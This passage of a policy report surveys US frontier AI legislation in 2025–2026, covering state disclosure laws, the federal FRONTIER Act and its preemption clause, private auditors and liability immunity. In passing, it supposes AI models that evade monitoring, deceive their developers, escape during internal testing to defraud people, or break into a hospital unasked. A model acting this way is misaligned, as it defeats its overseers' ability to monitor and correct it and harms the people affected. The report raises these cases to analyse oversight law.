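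So the states would hear about the theft two months after the company did, too late for a warning to save the patient. Lawmakers could fix much of this by requiring companies to report a theft even if no one has been injured. New York's office might partly fix it without new legislation, by using its power to add reporting requirements.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that the European Union's reporting duty also depends on how one term is read. It points out that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Legal uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain this. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold wants reporting to be mandatory, but also wants governments to be able to investigate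 and respond to serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments and companies roughly agree on how to oversee frontier AI but still disagree over definitions and scope, which have often held up legislation.

### The case for learning before prescribing

Disclosure is supposed to reduce risk indirectly, by changing what developers and the people watching them do. The most direct effect is to make voluntary promises binding. Without a law, a developer that has promised to test every model for hacking ability can quietly skip the tests when a rival is about to release something better. Under SB 53, the attorney general can fine the developer for skipping them, and the developer must publicly explain why if it drops the promise. John Bailey emphasizes this effect in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think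 tank. He considers mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Publication also lets customers, researchers and journalists compare companies. A developer whose framework is visibly weaker than its rivals' may lose business or staff, and the working group expected transparency to increase competition as well as public trust. This effect is less certain because it depends on customers caring about catastrophic risks that would fall mostly on other people.

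Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents are also meant to teach lawmakers enough to write better rules. If reports in 2027 revealed that several developers had each caught a model evading the same kind of monitoring, a legislature would know which method had failed and could require something better, whereas in 2025 it would have had to guess. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma," in which a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules and one that waits may leave people exposed. The dilemma has become more pressing since SB 53 passed, because models have now found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases.

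Three of the Carnegie writers also worked on the 2025 working group report, and one of them, Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, so their criticism of the approach is more informative than their support for it. Ziosi says that SB 53 should not be the final word, that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, and that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The stolen weights are an example of an incident the state might not learn about.

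The case for learning first also depends on small incidents coming before large ones and on legislators acting on the small ones. If the first serious misuse of a stolen model were a biological attack, the reports would arrive too late to help much.

### Developers write their own standard

The main objection is that a company can be fined for breaking its own rules but not for having bad ones. Suppose two developers each release a model without outside testing for biological risks. One had promised in its framework to use outside testers every time, while the other had written only that it would consider outside testing where appropriate. The first faces a fine and the second does not, although they took the same risk. This gives both companies a reason to make their next framework vaguer.

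Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a version of this objection when arguing that Congress should not simply copy SB 53. It wanted federal agencies to be able to turn the best industry practices into enforceable minimum standards. It also complained that SB 53 has no good way to keep up with the technology. The law does require California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting in 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and companies it covers, and the legislature would still have to adopt them.

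The group presented the RAISE Act as a better approach because it limited dangerous releases. Four months later New York removed that limit, so none of the three states now forbids developers from releasing a model that is too dangerous. New York's new office can demand more information from developers, but its rulemaking power does not obviously let it tell them which safeguards to use.

Supporters can answer that a vague framework is public, so critics can attack it, and that New York's demand for detail should make vagueness riskier there. All three laws also require a developer to explain how it takes account of national and international standards, which may bring weaker frameworks closer to the stronger ones as such standards appear. The best answer is that the disclosure laws leave negligence suits in place. A jury would compare the second developer's conduct with what a reasonable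 company would have done, whatever its framework said. If a legislature passed the same disclosure rules but also abolished those suits, the developer alone would decide how much care is enough.

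## One set of rules for a state or the nation

By mid-2026, three states had, or would soon have, frontier AI laws that were mostly alike but differed on reporting deadlines and audits. Developers would rather follow one set of rules, and several have asked Congress to write it. Uniformity settles which government makes the rules and whether any other government may add to them. It does not by itself make AI safer, because uniform rules can be strict or weak, and uniformity can also mean having no rules at all.

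California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule, adopted since the start of 2025, that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Otherwise San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could have written its own testing rules for models that people use all over the world. Overriding local rules is fairly easy to defend here because California put a working state law in their place, and a legislature that meets every year can tighten that law if it fails. It is much less clear that Congress would replace state rules with a working federal law, or tighten that law if it failed.

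### Floors, ceilings and one-for-one preemption

Suppose a state makes large developers admit auditors every three months, and the state picks the auditors. Congress then passes a law that requires one audit a year, by a firm the developer hires.

If the federal law is a floor, the state law stands. The developer has to comply with both, though some of its work for the state might also count toward the federal requirements. If the federal law is a ceiling, the state law is void because it requires more than the federal law does, and the developer faces one audit a year.

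One-for-one preemption is a ceiling that covers only the subjects on which Congress has written its own rules. Here it also voids the quarterly audits, because Congress has legislated on audits. If Congress had instead passed a law on incident reports and left audits out, one-for-one preemption would leave the quarterly audits in place, while a ceiling on all state regulation of AI development would still end them without replacing them.

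### The moratorium and the White House

The first serious federal attempt would have blocked state AI rules without setting federal ones. A provision in the 2025 budget package would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Laws that made AI easier to build or use were exempt. Under Senate rules, a budget package can pass by simple majority only if its provisions are really about the budget, so the Senate Commerce Committee made compliance with the ban a condition of receiving new federal broadband money. Weil, whose case for strict liability came up earlier, told Transformer for *The moratorium fight continues* that the new funding was a "fig leaf". Negotiators later cut the ban to five years, and in July 2025 the Senate voted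 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found onerous, and threatened those states' broadband funding. However, an executive order cannot void a state law, and a court challenge needs an existing legal ground. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes the order as part of a campaign that also included political pressure and proposals for Congress to preempt state laws.

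In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress for a national standard to replace state AI laws that the administration considered unduly burdensome, and to shield developers whose models other people misuse. States continued to legislate. New York finished amending the RAISE Act that same month, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it wanted federal rules instead. By June 2026 it was praising state laws as a model for Congress. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism", in which states work out a common legal framework that Congress then adopts nationwide. The company named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the foundation for a federal law and "not its endpoint". It wanted the federal law to require risk evaluations, published frameworks,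 yearly audits, incident reports, security for model weights and protection for whistleblowers.

In return, Congress would override state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States would keep authority over subjects such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. OpenAI proposed that the override take effect only once the federal framework was in place, which is a concession compared with the moratorium.

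The proposed override would still do more than replace each state rule with a matching federal one, because it depends on the risk a state law addresses, not on what the law requires companies to do. For example, New York dropped the RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal government would evaluate such models but could not block their release. New York could not restore its ban even though federal law would have no equivalent, because the ban would address the same risk.

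### The Great American AI Act

In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) led with the provision that caused the dispute, which would preempt state laws for three years. The draft was a compromise between Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, and Trahan, who had favored more oversight of AI.

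The draft ranged from teacher training to mass layoffs, but its frontier provisions mostly followed the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum found that its rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports closely matched theirs, and that it set the same 15-day deadline for incident reports as California. Unlike the state laws, the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. It also would have required developers to report a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, but its list of incidents left out models that deceive their developers. Large developers would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge safety practices.

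Under the draft, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. States could still enforce laws of general application and laws about what happens after deployment. The draft defined development to include training a model, setting its training objectives and deciding before release whether it was safe enough. It would almost certainly block a ban on releasing dangerous models, as well as the quarterly audit law, at least where that law covered development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the clause could override all three existing state frontier laws.

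The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labor, but considers the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* calls it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". In a report carried by ArcaMax, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption.

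### Why Bullock wanted the draft fixed before it passed

In *Congress Should Do Something*, the most careful assessment of the draft, Bullock (2026) judges it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but also worse than nothing. Bullock first argues that AI may have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, governments may have to intervene in complicated ways, and only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional authority to do that. It cannot acquire the necessary skill in a few months, so it should start now.

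Many people thought the draft's disclosure rules would add little to existing state rules. Bullock disagreed, because the draft would let the Commerce Department write regulations on what a safety framework must contain and how good it must be. California's SB 53 has no such provision. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's company, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that covers its risk practices only in brief and general terms. New York's financial regulator has some power to write rules, but Bullock doubted that it could supervise California software companies as closely as Commerce could.

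This all depends on whether the Commerce Department would make an effort. Bullock admitted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns, but said a law would at least be ready if a later scare changed minds. The draft would also have made a regulator of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models, and authorized $100 million a year for it.

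In exchange, the draft included a preemption clause. Some commentators read it as a one-for-one trade that would remove only the three frontier laws and others like them. Bullock would have found that "a very reasonable compromise" but did not expect courts to read the clause so narrowly. The draft's phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no earlier preemption law. The federal anti-spam law overrides state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject, so a judge can usually decide by reading the state law. Under the draft's wording, a judge would more likely ask what the state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, and federal law reserved that regulation to the federal government.

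By that reasoning, a state law that applies only to companies offering chatbots would still be at risk of preemption if those companies could comply only by retraining a model. Bullock was unsure whether the draft would preempt Idaho's child-safety law for chatbots. The draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems with the aim of producing child sexual abuse material, and it had no child-safety rules to replace that law.

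Bullock worried even more about future state laws. States would probably respond to more dangerous models in 2027, 2028 and 2029 with rules that were politically impossible in 2026, and the draft would forbid them. Since states pass AI laws far more easily than Congress does, the country might be left with a 2026 framework indefinitely. "Indefinitely" is somewhat overstated, because the ban would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. But AI capabilities can advance a lot in three years. Models went from first compromising a weakly defended simulated company network to compromising the UK government's hardest one within eight months.

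So the calculation is negative only because the preemption is so broad. Bullock was not arguing that Congress should wait. He expected that if Congress did nothing, there would be more improvised decisions like the one in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls, which were designed for other purposes, to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

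The sponsors narrowed the preemption seven weeks later. On July 23, with four cosponsors from both parties, they introduced the frontier parts of the draft as a separate bill, according to Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, measuring revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

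| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

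The spending test matters because a company can train a frontier model for years on investors' money. The June draft would have exempted such a company if it earned little. The July bill would require it to provide transparency and incident reports as soon as it crossed the computing threshold.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they had good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. They would have to report unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and deception by a model that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one was injured. In the earlier example of stolen weights, the developer would have to tell the Commerce Department within three days of discovering the theft, two months before the thieves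 attacked the hospital.

Commerce would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which partly addresses the complaint that developers write their own standard. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a company that ignored a duty for 30 days could owe $30 million. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and could sue to enforce the duties.

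The bill's most forceful provision lets the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer uses it only internally. The secretary would normally warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the government would have to show adequate evidence and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. This would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

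A company that disobeyed an order could owe $10 million a day. Anyone who willfully violated an order, or willfully got someone else to violate one, could go to prison for up to ten years. Unlike the criminal penalty that Y Combinator claimed was in SB 1047, this one is real, but it applies only when someone defies a specific order. If no order was in force, a developer whose model caused a disaster would commit no crime under this provision.

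The June draft would have banned state regulation of development, but the July bill would override state rules only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still pass laws of general application, protect minors, regulate how other companies use AI and set conditions for their own purchases. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. The bill would also displace the quarterly audit law. A state ban on releasing dangerous models would probably survive, because it is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reports. The July bill has no protections for whistleblowers, but those in California and Illinois would probably survive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the bill's lack of whistleblower protections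 and to the remaining preemption.

This is almost one-for-one, but the clause on incident reporting refers to "an AI model", not a frontier model. Read literally, it would stop a state from making the developer of a small medical model report safety incidents, even though the federal duty applies only above 10^26 operations. The June draft would have barred states from regulating many subjects for three years, while the July bill would permanently bar them from regulating a few.

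Bullock evidently thought this was a good trade. *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", while still wanting some changes. *ICYMI*, also from her office, quotes the consumer group Public Knowledge calling it "the best proposal (so far)".

### The case for one rulebook

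The simplest argument for national rules is that they would reduce paperwork. If ten states copy Illinois, a developer might have to commission ten audits of the same safety framework, each under different rules about who may conduct it. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The burden is modest so far because the three state laws share most of their text, but a fourth state would not have to copy them.

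A better argument is that a state's rules for frontier models affect people in other states, because a handful of companies train these models and release each one to the whole country. If New York forbade a release, the developer might be able to withhold the model from New Yorkers, but a New York rule about how to train the model would change it for everyone. People often defend state laws as experiments that other states can watch and then copy or avoid. That works for a minimum wage, which applies to jobs in one state, but Ohio could not avoid New York's training rule, and its voters would have had no part in the decision. This is also the best reason for overriding San Francisco, and it applies equally to California.

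The federal government also has knowledge and resources that states lack. OpenAI points to its classified intelligence, its experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its secure computers. A state official who receives a report that a model can help design a pathogen may have nobody on staff who can check it. In Trahan's collection, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the July bill for concentrating on the few companies at the frontier "through a coherent federal standard" and leaving everyone else alone.

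But the argument from expertise supports a federal law, and a federal floor would build the same expertise as a ceiling. Supporters of a ceiling have to show that extra state duties would do harm. Duplicate audits are one such harm, and espionage might be another, because each additional agency that holds a confidential account of a model's dangers gives spies another place to find it. The July bill somewhat weakens this point by letting any state attorney general sign up for the incident reports.

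Preemption may have been necessary to get a deal. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced a model with new hacking abilities. If no federal law could pass without overriding the states, someone who cared about federal capacity might reasonably accept that condition. Whether it was necessary depends on the votes in Congress, and the answer seems to have changed within the year.

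### What states would lose

The July bill is good evidence for the value of state experiments because much of it came from them. Its 72-hour deadline matches those of New York and Illinois. Its yearly compliance audit closely follows the Illinois law, including the requirement that auditors have "demonstrated competence". Its registration system resembles New York's. All three state laws date from after July 2025, so the ten-year moratorium would have blocked them and Congress would have had no state laws to borrow from.

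Frontier AI is still changing, so supporters of a ceiling cannot convincingly reply that the state experiments have served their purpose, a view that OpenAI's phrase "reverse federalism" more or less implies. The states improved on each other's rules within ten months, and fixing some gaps in the federal rules would require an act of Congress. Under the July bill, the Commerce Department could tighten many details, but it could only raise the computing threshold, not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, the federal system would no longer cover those models.

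The July bill would also override state laws before some of their federal replacements take effect. Suppose it had become law on March 1, 2027, and a model deceived its developer in April in a way that showed a serious new danger. California and New York would normally both require a report, but neither could enforce its rule because the override has no delayed start. The Commerce Department would have until late August to open its own reporting channel. Large developers would not have to publish federal frameworks or hire auditors until March 2028, and the IVO assessments might start even later, because they depend on when Commerce licenses the first IVO. Two of the duties that replace state law would apply at once: the transparency report for each new model, and the 24-hour report to law enforcement when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Verification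 & Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready.

The gap could also become permanent. A company might persuade a court that compulsory safety disclosures violate its freedom of speech. When courts strike down part of a law, they usually try to keep the rest, and nothing in the July text makes the override depend on the federal duties. The federal disclosure rules could therefore disappear while the ban on state disclosure rules remained. The bill's plainest defect is that it lacks a sentence limiting the override to state rules whose federal counterparts are in force. That sentence would fix this problem and could also close the gap at the start. Supporters of uniformity would give up very little, since a developer would still never face two sets of rules on the same subject.

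Funding is also in doubt. The June draft authorized funds for CAISI, while the July bill creates a new under secretary for AI security but authorizes no general budget. The bill's registration fees would cover only the cost of registration. If Congress failed to fund the office, three small working systems would have been replaced by a large one that existed only in statute.

### The revision that keeps stronger state laws

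Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. Trahan later produced a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this bill and two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would all leave stronger state laws in place, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan's bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. As of December 4, 2026, none of them was law.

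The revision makes federal law a minimum that states can exceed. The quarterly audit law would remain in force, as would any stricter rule a state passed after a future incident. If a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, California's would still apply. This resolves most of the objections to the July bill, but it also denies developers much of what they wanted from a federal law, since a company could end up with a fourth set of obligations on top of the three it already has.

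States could reduce that burden themselves. SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept incident reports filed under federal rules it has approved in place of state reports. If other states did the same for audits and frameworks, developers could file one set of documents almost everywhere, and each state could withdraw its approval if federal enforcement became lax. This would be less certain than a ceiling because companies would have to trust the states to cooperate, but Congress would not have to guess correctly in advance.

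### Lawsuits under each proposal

None of these proposals expressly bars the family's negligence suit in the hospital example. By Bullock's account, the moratorium would have overridden only state AI laws that were not generally applicable, and negligence law applies to everyone. OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors from responsibility" for severe harms. The White House's proposed shield would come closest to blocking the suit, because the attacker was a third party who broke the law.

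| Proposal | What it overrides | Quarterly state audits | Negligence suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific state laws, for ten years | Void | Survive as general law |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | State laws on the same frontier risks | Void | Survive |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" development, for three years | Void | Survive as general law |
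| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Void | Unnamed, but general law survives |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | No stronger state laws | Stand | Probably survive |

The July bill does not mention injury suits against developers. It protects a state's power to enforce generally applicable requirements "that do not target artificial intelligence developers", and negligence fits that description. A developer could still argue that a verdict finding it negligent for not hiring outside testers would in effect be a state audit rule. The exception for general laws is a good answer, but Congress could make the bill clearer by copying the state laws, which state that existing remedies remain.

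Liability rules specific to AI are more likely to be overridden than general ones. Suppose a state made frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. This law would not be general, because it targets developers. A court that looked at its practical effects might well decide that it regulated development and was void under the June draft. It would probably survive under the July bill, because liability is not one of the three subjects on which that bill overrides state law. If judges instead reached the same result by classifying frontier training as abnormally dangerous, as Weil suggested, they would be applying an old and general rule of injury law, and the June draft would have been less of an obstacle.

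The only explicit immunity in the July bill protects IVOs. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only in federal court and for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity covers losses from catastrophic risks, which the bill defines using the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. An IVO that carelessly approved a model's safeguards might therefore be liable if the model killed one hospital patient but not if it killed a thousand people.

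## Private auditors and insurers

Under both federal proposals of mid-2026, licensed private bodies would have assessed the largest developers. The idea predates the bills and responds to a problem that disclosure laws leave unsolved. Developers know how to test their models but write their own standards, and governments that could set those standards often lack the skill to test models. A publicly licensed private body, separate from the developer, might have that skill. An insurer might also assess developers, because it loses money when a company it covers causes harm.

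### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from licensed private firms. Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the buyers. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Each AI company would have to contract with one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules, monitor the company and be able to fine it. A company that found its regulator slow or expensive could switch. In theory, it could not switch to get a lower safety standard, because every regulator would have to meet the government's target or risk losing its license.

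Their main example for frontier models is biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer, including developers of open models, must have a contract with a licensed testing firm. A group of experts would license firms whose tests justified "high confidence" that a model did not make it easier for terrorists to produce listed toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and could replace this general principle with specific measurements as they learned more.

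Hadfield and Clark want private firms to do this work because they doubt that public agencies can invent testing technology as fast as companies invent AI. But they don't want industry to choose the goals. Private engineers wrote the safety standards for steam boilers in the 1830s, which was uncontroversial because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions. People disagree, however, about how much risk to accept in exchange for useful AI, and Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should settle these disagreements.

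The scheme works best where the government can count failures. If the self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, the government knows whose license to review. With biological attacks, good and bad regulators will probably both have a record of zero until an attack happens. The government would have to judge their methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it hoped the regulators would supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need technical skill to make the threat of revocation believable. They also say that each field needs enough business to support several regulators. That may be difficult when only a handful of companies train frontier models, even if, as they suggest, regulators operate worldwide.

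### Ball's offer of immunity

Hadfield and Clark would compel developers to take part, so the government need not offer them anything in return. Ball (2025) proposes a similar but voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private bodies, and a developer could choose one, meet its published standards and submit to annual audits. In exchange, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that others caused by misusing its models.

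The protection does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behavior, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during internal testing and defrauds strangers. Other statutes, such as consumer protection laws, still apply. In the hospital attack, the patient's family would lose an ordinary negligence suit against a certified developer. They could probably still sue in the case where the accounting firm's agent broke into the hospital unasked, because no user misused the agent.

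Ball defends the trade by arguing that AI will be a foundation for most other activity, like electricity or the telephone network, and that American law rarely makes such providers pay for their customers' crimes. Victims of telephone fraud, for example, cannot sue the phone company. Ball also argues that injury suits compensate people inefficiently. By the estimates Ball cites, victims receive roughly half of the money awarded and the rest goes to lawyers and administrative costs, while the federal program for vaccine injuries delivers about 85 percent. This comparison works against the proposal, though, because Ball would abolish the suits without creating a fund like the one for vaccines, leaving the patient's family with no compensation instead of roughly half of an award.

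If developers can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient. To discourage this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a private body's license if the body ignores violations and one of its clients causes a disaster. All of the body's clients would then lose their immunity. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax regulator, or at least worry about its other clients. But a commission may be less willing to use a penalty this harsh. If the three largest developers all had the same regulator, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and their lobbyists would warn the commission of this.

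Yearly audits also fit poorly with a product that changes constantly. Ball argues for regulating companies instead of individual models because developers update their models almost weekly. Regulating companies helps, but an audit in January would still give a developer immunity in October for a model the auditor had never seen. Ball does allow for weaker versions of the trade. The immunity could end above a set level of damage, such as $500 million, or it could become a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut.

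### What happened to SB 813

California considered a version of this trade in 2025. Under State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and Ball was a fellow there. In his announcement on the California Senate website, McNerney promised certified developers "certain legal protections". The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), more accurately called them "near total immunity", since certification at the time of an injury would have defeated any claim for personal injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct.

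This went well beyond Ball's proposal by protecting both grossly negligent developers and the businesses that used their products. The staff gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but still puts the cars on the road, where one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation if its plan was misleading, it systematically ignored the plan, it lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had certified caused significant harm. Revocation would not have helped people already injured, because their claims would have depended on whether the model was certified on the day they were hurt. The staff also warned of a race to the bottom among certifiers competing for clients, and the bill had no equivalent of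 Ball's collective penalty.

Business groups and trial lawyers both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce said its terms were vague and doubted that the attorney general's office had the necessary technical expertise. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that immunity was unnecessary because a developer that met a good private standard could already cite that in its defense. At the committee's hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption of due care. The presumption would protect only developers, and a victim could overcome it with contrary evidence.

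The bill stalled in another committee that May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and McNerney revived it in January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a very different bill by July, with a state commission, voluntary standards and no protection from lawsuits. The legislature then dropped the commission as well. The Assembly passed the final bill 67 to 6 and the Senate passed it 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it on September 9.

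As enacted, California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state law after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance opposed them because it did not want a separate California system while national and international standards were still developing.

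SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an auditor, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading about that bill. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed the state's criteria is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is essentially what the Consumer Attorneys had asked for. If the developer in the hospital case showed the jury a favorable audit, the family could still show what the auditor missed. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, according to PolicyRisk.

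California still has no general requirement that frontier developers undergo audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits, as Illinois now does, but the legislature removed that provision. Trade groups had objected to compulsory audits partly because they considered the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to build that industry first.

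### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check whether a company's statements about safety are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would look at misuse, unintended behavior by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Ball, Weil and the insurance researcher Trout are among the paper's dozens of contributors, though not every contributor endorses every claim.

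The paper's main recommendation is to audit the whole company, not just a model. A developer might protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, and an auditor who tested only the public service would miss this. Auditors should also examine the company's computing hardware, what it is used for, and how the company makes decisions. Unexplained computing use could mean the company is training an undisclosed model.

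Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, tested from outside, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal |
| 2: moderate | Months | Test logs, records of decisions, safety documents and staff in several departments | Careless practices, selective reporting of results, basic security failures |
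| 3: high | Several years | The internals of every model, and any process or decision | Subtler errors and undisclosed training |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by the company |

Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for frontier AI generally and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading companies. They thought the third and fourth levels might become possible in 2027 if developers and others invested heavily. Auditors had carried out a few assessments at the first level by January 2026.

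The level of an audit affects what it is likely to find. In an earlier example, a developer promised that two senior staff would approve any access to its weights, but a single contractor could copy them. A first-level auditor would read the promise and mostly take the company's word for it. A second-level auditor would interview security staff and check records, and would have a fair chance of discovering the contractor's access. If the company was actively hiding the problem, finding it might take a fourth-level audit, which does not exist yet. A law that gives legal weight to "an audit" without specifying the level could reward a company for three weeks of outside testing.

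Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire automatically when those conditions change. Automated monitoring would cover what changes quickly, such as a model's behavior, while people would periodically review slower-changing matters, such as the company's safety culture.

### When the audited company pays

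The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor with four clients may lose a quarter of its income if it gives one of them a failing result, and the other three will hear about it. It can keep clients happy without lying by choosing an easier test, accepting a weak explanation or putting the worst finding near the end of a long report.

Under SB 813, a verification organization may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. This prevents the company from paying a bonus for passing, but the organization may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again, which is probably the stronger incentive.

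Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw a careless firm's accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion who have worked in the industry. Limiting industry experience would make it harder to hire qualified staff, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at a frontier developer.

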